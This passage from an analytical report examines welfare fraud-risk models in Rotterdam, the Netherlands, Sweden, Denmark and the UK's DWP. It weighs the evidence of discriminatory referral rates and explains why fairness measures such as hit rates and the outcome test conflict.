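| 5% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The effect sizes from the dialect experiments can't go directly into this table because the researchers divided by the spread of the differences between paired texts, not by the spread of scores across people. They also measured adjectives and ratings of tweets, which an agency may never use to choose whom to investigate.

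The effect of a biased score on people also depends on how the organisation uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a website whose classifier scores comments containing "gay" too highly. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word will appear sooner than others.

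The evidence closest to real use comes from content moderation, where *Lost in Moderation* tested commercial services. It measured what the services flagged, not which posts their customers removed or which users they investigated. Hofmann and colleagues warn that dialect could already be affecting decisions where employers use language models to screen applicants' social-media posts, but they do not document a case.

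The risk probably also varies with the task. A claimant's dialect can more easily influence a judgement about whether the claimant seems honest than a comparison of documents with a caseworker's figures, which was the task in Chohlas-Wood's simulated system. An agency could test its own system by running the same files through it twice, changing only the dialect or the name, and counting how many referrals change.

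## What have investigations of systems in use found?

Lighthouse Reports ran this kind of test on a real welfare model, scoring the same people twice with one characteristic changed. An outsider needs the model, the results of the checks it led to, and the group each person belongs to in order to audit it fully. Outside investigators of the four European systems described here never had all three, and what they could establish depended on which were missing.

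### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to predict which of them were breaking the rules. The model's label for rule-breaking covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, the training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had found about half of them in breach.

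The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables. These included age, sex, district, about 20 measures of language, and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers, such as how well a person could influence others.

Reporters needed nearly two years to obtain the material. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) recounts that Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the charts' source code turned out to contain the real records, without names. These records included each person's characteristics but not what the city's investigators had found.

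They first scored the people in the unaltered training data to see how often the model would flag each group. They then made copies of the data in which everyone had the same value for one characteristic, such as one copy with only women and another with only men. Any difference in scores between the copies can only come from that characteristic. Like the city, they counted the top 10 percent of scores as high-risk.

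| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Has children | About twice as likely | Slightly more likely |
| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the gap between parents and other people came from characteristics that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other characteristics, by contrast, partly offset the penalty for being female. When the reporters changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch.

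Small differences in score could decide whether someone faced an investigation. In the WIRED article's example, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk and the danger zone starts at 27,000. Changing his sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The person is now a struggling single mother ranked 28,717th, inside the danger zone. These ranks are approximate because the reporters did not have everyone's scores. They simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that Rotterdam supplied.

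The city's evaluation found that the model was 50 percent more accurate than random selection. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Both descriptions can be true. Random checks in Rotterdam found a breach in about 21 percent of cases, so a 50 percent improvement would give a hit rate of about 32 percent. If that held for the 3,000 people with the highest scores, the model would flag 15 percent of all rule-breakers and 8.7 percent of everyone else, compared with 10 percent of each group in a lottery.

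Some of the inputs could hardly have carried much information about fraud. In certain fields, the software recorded any caseworker comment as a 1, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results". Half the people in the data had the language code 0, and the city did not know what that code meant. Lighthouse Reports found that people with this code were overrepresented among those rated high risk.

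Young people were especially underrepresented in the training data. People under 27 made up nearly 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative file would have contained about 880 of them, but this one had 52. By the formula given earlier, the strongest chance correlation from 315 irrelevant variables would be about 0.47 in a sample of 52 people, compared with 0.03 in the whole file. Yet age influenced the score more than any other variable, and young people scored highest. The WIRED article concludes that the model's scores for young people were based on a sample too small to be useful. That is a good reason to distrust the scores of people under 27, but scores fell steadily with age across the whole range, so the general effect of age did not depend on those 52 people alone.

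The way Rotterdam chose whom to investigate may have made some groups look riskier or safer in the training data than they were, as in the earlier example of tip-offs. The data mixed people drawn at random with people reported anonymously and people investigated under a "theme" covering a whole category, such as all men in one postcode. The city would not disclose how it had selected each person, so the reporters could not check.

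Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. The city had changed the selection of variables four times and then suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed external auditors warned of biased results and found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. By then, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people because of their high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

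### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Rotterdam, nationality could affect the score only through proxies. The Dutch tax authority used a model that included whether the applicant was a Dutch national as a direct input. The model selected childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand. The tax authority abandoned it after the scandal became public in 2019.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands can be entitled to the benefit, so the tax authority needed to know whether applicants had a right of residence, not their nationality. The data protection authority also found that the tax authority had kept records of about 1.4 million people's second nationalities after it no longer needed them. In 2021 the data protection authority imposed a fine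 of €2.75 million.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay sums far out of proportion to their mistakes, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into lasting debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Rules and officials' decisions caused much of this damage. Until late 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A small gap in the paperwork could therefore lead to a very large bill, regardless of why officials had opened the file. Officials also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. In 2014, for example, they cut off about 300 families without first establishing that each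 family had done something wrong.

The model could send foreign parents' applications to an official more often, and the all-or-nothing rule then made any mistake ruinous. It is not known how many of the victims came to officials' attention through the model, and Lighthouse Reports describes the extent of the model's role as unclear. The case is strong evidence that an authority used nationality as a sign of risk, but weaker evidence about what a learned model does on its own.

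### Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2013 it introduced a machine-learning model that scored applications for this benefit, and the highest scores automatically led to investigations by staff who deal with suspected intentional fraud. The model's variables and training data remain secret.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of refusals, beginning in October 2021. The agency would not say how many people the model had flagged, because it thought the answer could help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential. A senior official accidentally copied a reporter into an email that said "let's hope we are done with him!"

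The reporters instead got data from the ISF, a separate body that supervises the agency. The ISF had criticised the model's treatment of different groups in 2018, and it released the data behind that criticism at their request. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the data recorded whether investigators had found a mistake. Separate files recorded the person's sex, income, education, birthplace and whether they had a foreign background, meaning that they or both their parents were born abroad.

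This is the reverse of the situation in Rotterdam, where the reporters had the model but no outcomes. The table compares the first group in each row with the second. A hit-rate ratio above 1 means investigators found mistakes among a larger share of the people the model selected from the first group than from the second.

| Groups compared | Selection by the model | Selection of people who had made no mistake | Hit rate |
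|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

These ratios compare small selection rates, since the model selected about 1 in 190 of the roughly 978,000 people who applied for the benefit that year. Lighthouse Reports also had to estimate the size of each group from the random sample, which was 44 percent male with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That error alone could move the ratio of 1.5 for women to anywhere between about 1.3 and 1.7, which is not enough to remove the gap.

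In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Among the people the model selected, investigators found mistakes slightly less often in women than in men. The model therefore seems to have selected women on weaker evidence.

The results for the other groups are harder to interpret. Among the people selected, investigators found mistakes more often in those with a foreign background than in those with a Swedish one, so the model was not simply wrong about them. But people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those selected than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on the measure of fairness used.

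After the ISF's criticism, the agency designed its own test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected by the model is less than half or more than double its share of a random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data. Only people with degrees failed the first step, because their share had halved, and they passed the next one, so the agency would not have had to adjust the model. The limits are so loose that men could make up 44 percent of a random sample but just over 22 percent of those selected, or about 3.5 women for every man, and still pass.

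The agency's estimate of fraud also rested on an arbitrary choice. In a random sample, caseworkers found that 20.2 percent of applications included at least one wrongly paid day. The agency counted an application as fraud if it had two or more such days, although nobody had investigated whether the parents had acted on purpose. That threshold classified nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud, while a threshold of four days would have classified about 6 percent that way. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two. In 2022, it investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. Prosecutors reported 1,054 outcomes the next year, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

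The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting members of one group more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said its models were more accurate than random selection. When asked whether the agency should be more open, the official in charge of its fraud algorithms told Lighthouse Reports (2024), "I don't think we need to be."

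The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cited the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency answered in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case that November because there was no longer anything to inspect, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

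According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the European Union's new AI law, and because it now received absence data directly from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Unlike a risk score, an employer's record can show whether a particular parent was at work on the day they claimed to be at home.

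### Denmark

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays most Danish benefits, had up to 60 algorithms in 2019 for detecting fraud and for other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on documents about four of them, with many of the inputs and all of the weights blacked out, and on interviews with officials, benefit recipients and journalists.

The four models looked for different things:

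- "Fictitious employment" looks for people who invented or inflated a job to claim maternity benefit.
- "Unusual sickness absence" groups similar patterns of sick leave and picks out odd ones.
- "Really single" looks for people who claim extra child benefit or pension as single people but may have a partner.
- "Model abroad" looks for people who may have left Denmark without telling UDK.

UDK trained the maternity model on only 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016. If 20 percent of all claimants had some irrelevant trait, a sample of 30 cases could easily include anywhere from 2 to 10 people with it by chance. The model would then link the trait to honesty if the count was low, or to fraud if it was high. Amnesty International warns that if officials had mostly investigated low-paid people in 2016, the model could keep flagging low-paid people, since salary is one of its inputs. The documents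 did not show whom officials had investigated or how well the model performed.

"Really single" uses an isolation forest, a method that does not learn from past fraud. It repeatedly splits the records at random and measures how quickly each one ends up alone. Records that separate quickly are unusual, and UDK treats unusual living arrangements as a reason to look more closely. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of its methods, inputs about housing and residence appear to strongly influence the score. Officials said that an address with far too many residents for its size would be a warning sign.

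A model of this kind can single out a minority simply because it is a minority. *Coded Injustice* cites a 2022 study in which 3 percent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22 percent of those from Turkey and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. Sharing a home with grandchildren does not suggest that someone is hiding a partner. But Amnesty did not have the scores, so it could not check whether the model flagged these households more often.

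In 2023, 54 percent of the cases that officials opened because of "Really single" turned out to be legitimate. Amnesty International says UDK must ensure that false positives do not occur, but a statistical model can guarantee that only by flagging nobody. A hit rate of 46 percent may be much better than chance, but that can't be judged without the results of random checks.

Amnesty International's most serious criticism concerns UDK's use of "foreign affiliation", which it considers direct discrimination on the basis of nationality and ethnicity. "Model abroad" estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries from facts such as citizenship, border crossings, property and bank accounts. These ties are not formally a risk factor, but according to UDK's documents, investigators should concentrate on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area,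 where UDK finds residence harder to verify.

UDK replied that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad. A person can be flagged only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties to another country, and citizenship alone counts as a weak tie at most. An official response published by the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, adds that the data unit uses no information on ethnicity or religion, and that citizenship is not sensitive personal data.

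This reply addresses the suggestion that a foreign passport is enough to get someone flagged, but it does not settle whether citizenship improves the model. UDK had compared the strength of people's ties with the results of earlier investigations and found that it made sense to focus on those with stronger ties outside the area. But the comparison could only include people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. A real connection is also plausible, since an official said that pensioners with foreign citizenship have more reason to move abroad. Amnesty International recommends directly checking where someone pays tax, which would depend less on such generalisations.

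According to Samaa TV's *Denmark's AI-driven welfare system risks discrimination over surveillance*, David Nolan, who co-wrote the report, said that 90 percent of the cases flagged by "Model abroad" prove not to be fraudulent. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show how the mistakes are divided between Danes and foreigners.

Amnesty had asked for figures that could show this. UDK refused a joint audit, saying the data were sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. It also said it held no demographic data to match with the scores and that it overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. Amnesty called for the system to be paused. UDK maintained that its controls complied with Danish and European law and that a caseworker reviewed every case.

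### Spurious correlation or unequal referral?

The Swedish data on women come closest to showing a spurious correlation in a working system. The model selected women more often than men, although women in a random sample made no more mistakes and checks on the women it selected found mistakes less often. Something in the model was associated with being a woman but not with making more mistakes. Outsiders can't identify it because the agency keeps the variables secret. The agency may also have trained the model to find costly mistakes, and women's mistakes may have been larger, but the data show only whether a person made a mistake, not its size.

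| System | What outsiders could examine | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The model and people's characteristics, but no outcomes | Language, sex and family status changed the scores; whether they reflected real risk is unknown |
| Childcare benefits | The use of nationality, but not the model's share of the harm | Nationality counted as a sign of risk; its predictive value is unknown |
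| Sweden | Outcomes by group, but no model | Women's higher referral rate did not match their rate of mistakes |
| Denmark | Partial descriptions, with no outcomes by group | Some inputs could disadvantage migrants; the size of any gap is unknown |

The Rotterdam test provides the best evidence of how a model produces unequal referral, because changing one field in a file changed the score. But it cannot show whether people with poor Dutch misreport their income more often, perhaps because they misunderstand the forms, or whether officials had just checked them more. The meaningless language code and the comment fields are more likely to be artefacts, although a blank field might reflect how a caseworker had handled the file.

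Rotterdam could have settled much of this itself. It had investigated some welfare recipients at random and had the results, so it could have compared breaches among people with good and poor Dutch without the distortion caused by tips and theme investigations. UDK could not make a similar comparison from the records it says it keeps. It would have to start saving its scores, check some people at random and obtain group totals from another authority, as DUO did from Statistics Netherlands.

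## When does unequal scrutiny reflect unequal risk?

Most agencies make few random checks, so auditors trying to find out whether a group breaks the rules more often usually have to rely on the results of checks the model triggered. Those results can be evidence of unfair treatment, but they are easy to misread. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has published some of these results for the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances, and the department and its critics draw opposite conclusions from them.

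### Comparing hit rates

Suppose a model flags 300 of the 10,000 people in one group and 100 of the 10,000 in another, and checks confirm fraud in 30 cases from each. The hit rate is 10 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second. The model flagged 200 more people in the first group, but the checks found no more fraud there than in the second, which suggests that it flagged people in the first group on weaker evidence.

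Under the outcome test, an agency is over-flagging a group if it flags that group more often than others and those flags prove right less often. The test is usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to mortgages. If a bank holds minority applicants to a stricter standard, those it accepts should default less often than other borrowers. The Swedish model's results for women are a real example of the test.

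An auditor can apply the test without seeing the model or knowing how common fraud is in each group. The test also seems to allow for real differences in risk, because if one group commits more fraud, a good model can flag more of its members without lowering that group's hit rate.

### How one threshold can produce two hit rates

The test's weakness is that a hit rate is an average over everyone flagged, while a threshold sets only the minimum risk for being flagged. Suppose an agency knows each person's true risk of fraud and flags everyone above 20 percent, whatever their group.

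| | Flagged people with 25% risk | Flagged people with 80% risk | Expected frauds | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 | 30.5 | 30.5% |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 52.5% |

The agency has treated people with the same risk in the same way, yet group A's hit rate is far lower because most of its flagged members are only slightly above the threshold. If the agency flagged twice as many people in group A, with the same mix of risk levels, the group's hit rate would still be 30.5 percent. Group A would have more flags and fewer hits per flag than the other group, and the outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

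The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold to 10 percent for group B alone and so flags another 20 of its members, each with a 15 percent risk. Group B's hit rate falls to 46 percent, still well above group A's, so the test would not detect the harsher rule.

A better comparison uses only the people just above the threshold. In the table, they have a 25 percent risk in both groups. Under the harsher rule, they have a 15 percent risk in group B and 25 percent in group A. But for this comparison an auditor needs individual scores and enough checked cases near the threshold to measure a difference.

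Even that comparison can miss unfairness if the model lacks relevant information. Suppose that among 100 people, 75 have a 10 percent risk and 25 have a 70 percent risk. A model without the information to distinguish the two groups would give all 100 people the average risk of 25 percent, and the agency would flag everyone. The score is correct on average, but with that information the agency would have flagged only the 25 people at higher risk.

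### Why measures of fairness conflict

Someone who has done nothing wrong may care less about the hit rate than about the chance of being flagged. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how the two are linked. Rearranging the earlier formula for the hit rate $h$, with base rate $b$, catch rate $c$ among the guilty and wrong-flag rate $w$ among the innocent, gives

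$$w = c \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-h}{h}$$

Suppose 2 percent of group A and 4 percent of group B commit fraud. If the hit rate and the catch rate are the same for both groups, innocent people in group B must face a higher risk of a wrong flag. When base rates differ, the agency can match any two of these three measures across the groups, but then the third will differ.

| | Hit rate | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged |
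|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 60% | 2.9% |
| Group B, same hit rate and catch rate | 30% | 60% | 5.8% |
| Group B, same catch rate and wrong-flag rate | 47% | 60% | 2.9% |
| Group B, same hit rate and wrong-flag rate | 30% | 29% | 2.9% |

A model can have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for every group only if the groups have the same base rate, the model never flags an innocent person, or it never catches a guilty one.

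Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher-risk. The company that sold the score replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be correct because the recorded rate of reoffending differed between the groups.

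The formula doesn't determine which measure an agency should equalise. It also doesn't show that any particular gap is unavoidable, because $b$ is the true base rate and, with selective labels, a difference in *recorded* fraud is not enough to prove that the true rates differ.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

New Universal Credit claimants who can't pay their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Fraud rose sharply after the DWP opened online applications. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office estimate of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

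The DWP added several controls, including a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Engineers trained it on the outcomes of past requests, according to the DWP's transparency record. High-scoring requests go to an official, who approves or declines them. The official doesn't see the score and isn't told that the model made the referral. Officials also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk, so they can't assume every case is suspicious.

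In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It calculated a referral rate and a hit rate for each group, then divided each rate by that of a comparison group. It counted a referral as correct if an official declined the advance. A declined advance is weaker evidence than proof of fraud, since officials may turn down honest applicants or pay dishonest ones.

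The first two columns of figures below are the department's. The last is a calculation explained after the table.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Hit rate | Wrong referrals per request, if the comparison group's hit rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | 2.3 times |
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | 1.5 times |
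| Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–44 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times | 1.0 times |
| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times | 1.4 times |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | 3.3 times |
| Ages 66 and over | Ages 35–44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times | 65 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | 1.1 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | 0.4 times |

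The figures for people aged 66 and over come from only 0.1 percent of the requests. Most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit. The few exceptions claim through a partner or have moved from the older tax credits. The DWP advises treating these figures with caution because the sample is small.

Because no referral rate can exceed 100 percent, the ratio of 49.24 means that the model referred at most about 2 percent of requests from people aged 35 to 44, the main comparison group.

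### How many people does the model wrongly refer?

Neither of the department's ratios directly shows how much more often people in a group face a check that finds nothing. Let $f$ be the comparison group's referral rate and $h$ its hit rate. A share $f(1-h)$ of its requests leads to a wrong referral. If another group has $R$ times the referral rate and $r$ times the hit rate, the ratio between the two groups' wrong referrals per request is

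$$\frac{Rf(1-rh)}{f(1-h)} = R \times \frac{1-rh}{1-h}$$

The DWP published $R$ and $r$ but not $h$, so the table uses an assumed value of 30 percent for $h$. The ratio for nationality barely depends on this assumption. It is 2.3 if $h$ is 10 percent and 2.4 if $h$ is 60 percent. The ratio for ages 55 to 65 depends on it more, varying from 2.9 to 4.6 over the same range of $h$. These ratios count wrong referrals as a share of all requests, not just legitimate ones, but the difference is small if fraud is rare.

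Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and officials decline 30 of them. Of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, it would refer 227, and officials would decline about 66. The hit rates are almost equal, but about 161 non-UK nationals are referred without good reason, compared with 70 UK nationals.

This result passes the outcome test, because the department's ratio of 0.97 is not statistically different from 1. If officials' decisions are accurate, the model finds 2.2 times as many frauds per request among non-UK nationals. The published ratios are consistent with at least two explanations for this. Fraud may be 2.2 times as common in non-UK nationals' requests, with the model catching the same share of it in both groups. Or fraud may be equally common in both groups, with the model catching 2.2 times as large a share of it among non-UK nationals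 and missing more among UK nationals.

The DWP mixes some low-risk requests in with its referrals to monitor how much fraud the model misses. They could help distinguish between these explanations, but the department's assessment does not report their results by nationality or age. If there are only a few hundred such requests, they may also contain too few frauds to compare groups.

Officials may judge one group less accurately than the other even when the score is hidden from them. If an official declines a request because they find foreign documents harder to verify, the refusal counts as a correct referral. Non-UK nationals' true hit rate would then be lower than the published one.

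The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often, and officials confirmed a much smaller share of the referrals, but that doesn't prove the model overestimated their risk. In the earlier example with one threshold, group A's hit rate was also 0.58 times group B's, although the agency treated equal risks equally. The DWP has the individual scores, so it could test this by comparing people of different ages who scored just above the threshold.

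### How the department judges fairness

DWP counts it as a good outcome if a group's referral rate and hit rate are both higher than the comparison group's, or both lower. It takes this as a sign that the model refers the group about as often as its level of fraud warrants. But a hit rate measures fraud only among the people referred, and the level in the whole group may be quite different.

Couples pass the department's test because both of their ratios are below 1, but their hit rate is only about a quarter of single claimants'. If officials declined 30 of every 100 single claimants referred, they would decline about 7 of every 100 couples referred. Couples would then face slightly more wrong referrals per request than single claimants, even though the model refers them less often. Couples face more wrong referrals per request whenever single claimants' hit rate is above about 21 percent.

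The test can also find a problem where there is none. Suppose a group commits fraud at twice the rate of other groups, and the model catches the same share of fraud in each group with the same hit rate. The group's referral rate would be twice as high but its hit rate would be equal, so the department would treat the two measures as inconsistent.

The assessment is also unclear about nationality. The department calls non-UK nationals' hit rate "equivalent" to that of UK nationals, but elsewhere it lists non-UK nationals among the groups with a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals and gives this as a reason to retrain the model.

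Age was the only protected characteristic the DWP could test, by its own classification. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about other characteristics, but the DWP uses the answers only if at least 70 percent of claimants respond, and too few of those referred had done so. The DWP says its data on couples, illness and nationality cannot stand in for marriage, disability or any other protected characteristic. It also says nationality is not itself protected, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

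A test can still be possible when data on people's group membership are missing. Investigators used group totals to study Dutch student grants, and names and neighbourhoods to study American tax audits. Both methods have errors, but they can detect a large gap between groups.

### Minimal concern or an unjustified tool?

The department concluded that concern about discrimination was minimal and that continuing to use the model was reasonable. It argued that checking everyone before payment would burden all honest claimants, and that a person makes every decision. A refusal doesn't stop someone from applying again or end their Universal Credit claim. The department also cited the median delay of one day, although a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

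These safeguards may reduce the harm from a wrong referral, but they don't explain why some groups receive more referrals. The DWP also warns against concluding that these groups are more dishonest, because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances and their requests may resemble those of honest people in the group. If so, the honest people still go through the extra checks.

The department also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample, which it describes as an equal mix of requests rated high-risk and low-risk. Taken literally, that could not give a ratio of 2.9. If half the control sample were high-risk requests, its hit rate would be at least half the model's, so the model could be at most twice as effective. The department may have weighted the results to represent all requests, but it does not mention this in its description.

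Suppose the figure compares the model's referrals with requests drawn at random. A model that refers 2 percent of requests and finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection would catch about 6 percent of all fraud. The model can also perform poorly for particular groups despite its overall figure. If its hit rate for single claimants were 2.9 times that of random checks, its hit rate for couples would be only about 0.7 times the random-check rate.

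*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to the parliamentary committee that examines government spending, puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. In that time, officials declined about 7,000 requests that the model had referred. If 30 percent of referrals were correct, the model would have referred around 7,800 requests a year, some 5,400 of them wrongly. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores nearly one million requests a year, so it would have referred under 1 percent of them.

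The DWP credits the model with helping to cut estimated advances fraud by more than half. But as Schofield acknowledged, the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances and infers the amount of fraud from its wider statistics. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and zero to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish how far fraud fell. Schofield also attributed most of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole.

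Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. The department did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model. It replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

Other critics object that outsiders cannot check the department's conclusions. Trendall counted 17 fields in the transparency record from which the department had withheld information because it said publication could help fraudsters. Amnesty International told the committee that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then used the missing data as an excuse. The Public Law Project had earlier complained that the department would not explain how it would decide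 whether a system was non-discriminatory. Under the 2025 assessment, a gap is "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, but there is no rule for when a notable gap should stop the model.

By 2025, the department already had evidence of these gaps. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment then either. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the government to halt any tool with an unexplained bias. That standard would be demanding, because even a model that measured risk perfectly could refer groups at different rates. But the department has the scores and the low-risk sample, so it could explain much more than it has.

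### Retraining and a second model

The department promised in July 2025 to retrain the model to reduce the gaps for age and nationality. Retraining on past outcomes may not be enough, because those outcomes depend partly on which requests the old model referred.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA had visited the department and seen classified information. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports an assurance that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects were not at increased risk of disadvantage from the model.

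The assurance about nationality is compatible with the referral ratio of 2.27, because proxies for nationality could produce that ratio. The broader conclusion is harder to assess because the department's ratio covers all non-UK nationals, and the ratio for EU citizens alone could be higher or lower. If EU citizens are also referred at a higher rate than UK nationals, the IMA cannot have counted an extra check as a disadvantage.

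The ratios discussed here describe the model in 2024–25, before the promised retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, concerns that assessment.

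In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and the rates by protected characteristic. The answer published by UK Parliament gives none of these figures. The department denies that such models refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation. That can be accurate without covering the Advances model, which refers requests for payment to an official for review.

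The department is still testing the second model in live use. It selects claims for Targeted Case Review, which checks whether people receive the right amount. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that staff would make all the decisions, and that the test had raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that the department may find underpayments as well as overpayments. Being selected could therefore benefit some claimants.

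A review can also demand much more of a claimant than a one-day wait for an advance. Big Brother Watch expects the department to review more than two million people by the end of the decade, and says the department asks them for documents with little explanation. One man told the group that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain". If the new model had a gap like the one for non-UK nationals, each wrong referral would probably burden the claimant more.

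## Can the disparity be removed, and should models choose whom to check?

The DWP promised to retrain its model, but training on the same kind of records can reproduce the same gaps. An agency has to change the variables, the weight it gives past cases, the threshold for flagging people, or the way it collects outcomes to narrow them. Each change can shrink one gap but leave another unchanged or widen it. Amsterdam tried several of these remedies together and gave up after a trial on real applicants. Amnesty International has since called for a ban on such systems.

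### Deleting variables

The simplest remedy is to delete the group variable. Without it, a model cannot add points for nationality directly, as the Dutch childcare benefits model could. Other variables can still carry the same information, and this led to large gaps in Dutch student grants and American tax audits. An agency that deletes the variable from all its files also loses the easiest way to measure the gap, unless it stores group data separately and uses them only for tests.

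A stricter rule is to delete every variable unless someone can plausibly explain how it would lead to fraud or error. Rotterdam's language code 0 would have failed this test, because the city did not know what the code meant.

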